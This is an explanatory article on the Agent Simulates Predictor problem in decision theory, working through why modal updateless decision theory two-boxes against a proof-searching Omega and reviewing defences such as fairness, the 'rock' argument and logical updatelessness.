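A ZFC proof of what the agent does has to cover both of Omega's possible predictions, because ZFC can't prove which one Omega makes. Omega's axioms are those of ZFC, which proves A()=2, so ZFC would prove A()=1 only if it were inconsistent. Omega therefore predicts two-boxing exactly if ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove.

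The agent two-boxes whether or not ZFC is consistent, but it gets $1,000 only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, Omega would find a proof of A()=1 and fill the box, so the agent would get $1,001,000.

### Why one-boxing provably yields $0

PA+Π1 can prove what Omega predicts, even though ZFC can't:

1. ZFC has a proof of A()=2. The proof is a finite list of statements, so PA can check it.
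2. "ZFC is consistent" is an axiom of PA+Π1, so ZFC has no proof of A()=1.
3. Omega fills the box only if ZFC proves A()=1, so Ω()=2.
4. With an empty box, one-boxing pays nothing, so A()=1 → U()=0.

In Agent Trusts Predictor, Omega could use the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to predict the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), the agent's system uses the same axiom to work out Omega's prediction.

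The conditional in step 4 is vacuously true because the agent never one-boxes. But its proof uses Omega's prediction rather than A()≠1, which PA+Π1 can't prove. As in ordinary Newcomb, a proof of A()≠1 would lead the agent to one-box, so a sound system would have proved a false statement, which is impossible.

For the same reason, PA+Π1 does not prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. That statement and step 4 would together imply A()≠1. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* noticed the same pattern in the model with a limited ZFC search, where the agent's system proves that one-boxing yields $0 but not that it yields $1,000,000. The commenter found this more worrying than if the system had proved both or neither.

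In Agent Trusts Predictor, the agent's system, ZFC, can't prove which action Omega predicts. ZFC proves that Omega's prediction matches the agent's action, so a proof of the prediction would also be a proof of the action. If ZFC proved that the agent takes one action, the agent would take the other, which is impossible if ZFC is sound. ZFC can therefore prove only that the prediction and action match, which implies that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. In ASP, PA+Π1 proves that Omega predicts two-boxing, so if the agent one-boxed, Omega would be wrong and the closed box would be empty.

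## Does the losing case show a fault in updateless or modal decision theory?

A program that returns 1 without computing anything gets $1,000,000 from Omega in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), because ZFC proves A()=1 in a few lines. Modal UDT with a second-level oracle gets $1,000 from the same Omega. This difference counts against modal UDT only if the model captures Drescher's problem and the defences of two-boxing fail.

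### How well does the model fit Drescher's story?

Omega's stronger axioms represent its general understanding of the agent, and the agent's second-level oracle represents its ability to simulate Omega. The ZFC proof also follows Drescher's argument closely, since both show that the agent two-boxes whichever prediction Omega makes. Omega never has to follow the agent's search, which it couldn't do with only a halting oracle.

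Modal UDT resembles Drescher's agent less closely in how it uses the prediction. Drescher's agent assigns probability 1 to the prediction and then compares the payoffs in one column of the table. Modal UDT has no probabilities and doesn't learn Omega's prediction in a separate step. It checks which conditionals PA+Π1 proves, and the prediction matters only because the proofs can use it. Modal UDT also can't choose not to simulate Omega, because its oracle covers every proof in the system. One participant in the 2010 discussion of ASP later preferred a version in which the agent may simulate Omega but doesn't have to.

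The model also treats strong axioms and computing power as separate advantages. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, points out that they aren't separate for a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Given enough time, it learns to trust the theorems of stronger systems. Demski still sets up a version of ASP by giving the agent more time than the predictor, so the problem doesn't depend on the contrast between ZFC and PA+Π1.

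### Is Omega just a rock?

When Slepnev listed ASP as an open problem in 2010, one reader replied that the predictor is in effect a rock, because its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. On this view, the problem statement stipulates a rock that predicts two-boxing. An agent that finds a full box faces a different rock, so comparing the two agents' winnings means comparing unrelated problems.

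Drescher answered that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but that UDT's own result is not enough reason to accept that sense as correct. Slepnev agreed. A human can win in this situation but UDT can't, and Slepnev thought nobody yet fully understood what this implied.

In a reply posted in the same thread 13 years later, a commenter points out that Omega reasons about the agent. A rock would give the same output for every agent, but this Omega would predict one-boxing for an agent that it could prove would one-box. The reply concerns UDT 1.1, a version of Dai's theory that chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. UDT 1.1 doesn't update on its observations, but it does update on mathematical facts it works out. Drescher's argument therefore still applies, and Omega can infer that the agent will two-box.

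Omega does look like a rock to the agent, since PA+Π1 proves Ω()=2. But in Agent Trusts Predictor, Omega is also a separate program that never runs the agent, and its prediction is also a fixed mathematical fact. The agent there gets $1,000,000 because ZFC can't prove what the prediction is. The rock defence therefore depends on the rule that an agent should treat Omega's output as fixed whenever it can prove that output. This rule costs the agent $999,000 in ASP, so the defence needs an independent argument for it.

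Doing worse than a simpler program isn't always a fault, though. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of agents, used the game of chicken to make this point in the comments under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a 2023 post by Dai. An agent following any sensible theory swerves when its opponent is a rock that always goes straight. Two identical agents following an ideal theory would reach a symmetric outcome, such as flipping a coin to decide who swerves, so the rock does better against such an agent than the agent's own copy does.

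The program that always one-boxes benefits from being inflexible in the same way. But if someone has left the closed box empty without making any prediction, it gets nothing, while a two-boxer gets $1,000. A good theory would two-box there and one-box against an Omega that reasons about the agent. Modal UDT with a second-level oracle can't distinguish these two problems, because in both, PA+Π1 proves that one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000.

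### Does the agent lack reason to trust Omega?

Another defence comes from a comment on LaVictoire's earlier model, in which the agent's system is PA and Omega searches ZFC proofs up to a length limit. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't rule out that Omega might be using a system that proves falsehoods. One could argue that the agent is therefore right to two-box.

In LaVictoire's oracle model, "ZFC is consistent" is an axiom of PA+Π1, so the defence fails as stated. The consistency of ZFC ensures that any Π1 statement it proves is true, because ZFC could refute a false one by checking a counterexample. But when the agent has a second-level oracle, "A()=2" isn't generally equivalent to a Π1 statement, and consistency doesn't guarantee that ZFC is right about it.

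PA+Π1 can't supply the missing guarantee. LaVictoire doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the definitions:

1. Suppose PA+Π1 proves "if ZFC proves A()=2, then A()=2".
2. ZFC does prove A()=2, and PA+Π1 can check that proof. So PA+Π1 proves A()=2.
3. PA+Π1 then proves, vacuously, that one-boxing yields $1,001,000.
4. The agent finds this proof in its first pass and one-boxes, so PA+Π1 has proved something false. But PA+Π1 is sound, so the supposition in step 1 is wrong.

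(The agent could avoid one-boxing at step 4 only by first finding a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. PA+Π1 also proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, so it would then prove A()=1 as well as A()=2 and be inconsistent.)

If the agent asks about one-boxing first at each payoff, "A()=2" is equivalent to the consistency of PA+Π1. The argument is the same as the one in Agent Trusts Predictor that made "A()=1" equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, with the two actions swapped. PA+Π1 can't prove ZFC's theorem about the agent, because it would then have to prove its own consistency.

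The agent can't prove that Omega is right about it, but it loses in ASP because it proves the prediction itself. Even if it could add a proof that Omega is right to its proof that the box is empty, it would learn only that it was about to two-box.

### Is the problem unfair?

For any decision theory, it is possible to construct a problem that penalizes agents for using it. For example, a problem might reward only agents that pick the first option in alphabetical order. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a LessWrong question, asks whether ASP is unfair in a similar way. The questioner accepts Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on the decision the agent makes. In ASP, the agent's algorithm seems to matter too, because the predictor can reliably predict only algorithms below a certain complexity.

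Fallenstein precisely defined fairness for modal decision theories, which, like modal UDT, refer to their environment only through claims about what is provable. Under this definition, a decision problem is fair if it is **provably extensional**, meaning that provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Ordinary Newcomb qualifies because U runs A() and uses only the result.

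A predictor that searches for proofs can treat two agents differently even when they act alike. Suppose one agent always one-boxes, and another one-boxes if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, both one-box, but ZFC can prove this only of the first. Omega in ASP therefore fills the first agent's box, and that agent gets $1,000,000, while the second finds an empty box and gets nothing.

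ASP is therefore not extensional. Agent Trusts Predictor isn't either, if any agent may take part. An agent that one-boxes if and only if PA+Π1 is consistent would get nothing from that problem's Omega, because PA+Π1 can't prove its own consistency. The lemma shows that the payoff depends only on the action for agents that choose by asking a halting oracle a fixed, finite set of questions. If this definition made ASP unfair, it would also make Agent Trusts Predictor unfair, even though modal UDT gets that problem right.

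Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as any agent on provably extensional problems. For each such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome when it searches for proofs in PA+φ. The simplest such φ states which outcome each action leads to. PA+φ then proves that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better one. If it did, the agent would take that action and, because PA+φ is sound, get an outcome that no agent can get.

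*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which a reader had suggested. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival modal theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does there and what the rival gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that a strong enough consistency axiom settles every statement of this kind, so there is no need to write a special axiom for each problem and rival. One such axiom states that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. The next stronger one states that PA does not prove that it proves its own inconsistency, and so on.

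No single version of modal UDT is optimal on every extensional problem. Fallenstein formalised an argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone, which constructs an "evil" problem for any given theory T. The problem computes what T would do in that same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to every agent that acts as T would and the best outcome to every other agent. The problem is extensional because agents that act alike get the same outcome, but T can't get the best one. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can, because it can work out what T does and do something else. In ASP, by contrast, giving the agent more deductive power makes it lose.

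The optimality proof covers environments that run the agent. It doesn't cover environments that predict the agent by searching for proofs, and LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a pair of simple problems of this kind that no modal theory can solve together. The agent can take action a or action b. Problem 1 gives the good outcome exactly if PA proves that the agent takes a, and Problem 2 gives it exactly if PA proves that the agent takes b. A program that always takes a succeeds in Problem 1, and one that always takes b succeeds in Problem 2. The proof that no modal theory succeeds in both is short:

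1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every claim of provability that the theory consults would be true. The theory would then take the same action in both problems. PA can prove this.
2. To succeed in both problems, the theory needs PA to prove that it takes a in Problem 1 and b in Problem 2.
3. PA would then prove that the two actions differ and, by step 1, that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent PA can't do this.

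The result shows that changing the search order or the default action won't produce a modal theory that handles every proof-based predictor. But it doesn't justify modal UDT's loss in ASP, because ASP is one problem rather than a pair, and a constant program can win it. The result also assumes that the agent and the environment use the same notion of provability, which they don't in the oracle model.

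The answers on LessWrong disagree about how much formal fairness matters. One respondent had defined three classes of fair problems, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. To this respondent, ASP didn't seem to fit any of these classes or to be fair in spirit. Another respondent imagined a long sequence of ASP problems in which a logical inductor makes the predictions. The inductor would eventually learn any policy the agent followed, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy would matter.

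*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* gives a third answer, which is to judge a problem by whether it captures part of a real one, and connects ASP with bargaining. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this, and the agent's best response is to write 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, so the better predictor again ends up with less. The human needs only a general argument about UDT to predict the agent's response, so the case is hard to dismiss as an artificial punishment for one algorithm.

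### Can the agent choose before it knows the prediction?

Knowing the prediction hurts the agent, so one remedy is for it to choose its response beforehand. Dai's agent already does this with observations, such as the coin in counterfactual mugging. **Logical updatelessness** would extend this to facts the agent can calculate. If Omega replaced the coin with a hard-to-compute digit of some number, the agent would decide whether to pay before computing the digit. In ASP, it would decide to one-box while it still expected Omega's prediction to match its policy.

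Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for ASP in which the agent considers its choice early enough for the predictor to simulate it doing so. A reader asked whether the agent would still one-box if the predictor also had stronger axioms, as it does in the oracle model. The agent might take its own two-boxing as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent. Mennen had no proof that this wouldn't happen, and thought the algorithm would behave reasonably only if the agent didn't trust itself too much. Such limited self-trust would be a serious flaw in an agent that has to plan a series of decisions.

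Demski's version, called policy selection, uses a logical inductor twice. The agent first runs it for a short time f(n), such as the logarithm of n, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full time n and applies the policy to what it has learned. In ASP, the predictor has time g(n), less than n, and fills the box if it gives one-boxing a high enough probability, for example at least 95%. The agent has time to compute the prediction exactly. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can also compute which policy the agent chooses. The best policy is then to one-box predictably, with a probability just above 95%.

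Demski nevertheless calls this "just a dirty trick", because whether it works depends entirely on the choice of f. The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the fact that it should not update on, and the method doesn't identify that moment. Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in a comment that adding more stages doesn't help. He said that the agent can choose with too little information or too much, and that no general rule can find the right time without already knowing which information to use. Demski was also fairly sure that policy selection fails in another problem, Troll Bridge. There the agent eventually accepts an argument, based on Löb's theorem, for not crossing a bridge that is normally safe, and making f grow more slowly only delays this.

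By 2019 Demski doubted that the approach could work when several agents use it. Policy selection succeeds in ASP because the predictor responds to a policy the agent has already chosen. If both sides try to choose first, each has to commit while knowing as little as possible about the other, which is a poor way to coordinate. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) argues that such difficulties remain even when updatelessness is correctly understood as deciding in advance whether an action should depend on information, rather than as avoiding information.

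In a 2023 post, Dai listed logical updatelessness among seven problems, most of them "wide open", and was unsure whether UDT is even on the right track. Kosoy disagreed, saying that later work on how agents learn suggests that UDT's recommendations are largely right, although none of the old formalizations is. ASP gives some support to this distinction because modal UDT, as defined, can lose money by proving more, while Dai's original idea of choosing a policy without updating points towards one-boxing if it can be extended to logical facts.

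Another approach removes the difference in power between the agent and the predictor. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a foundation for game theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of an agent's environment. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can call the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. All the players are then on one level, so none can simulate the others from a higher level, as the agent does in ASP. But the agents they build with this oracle use causal decision theory, so they would two-box in Newcomb's problem even without an advantage over Omega.
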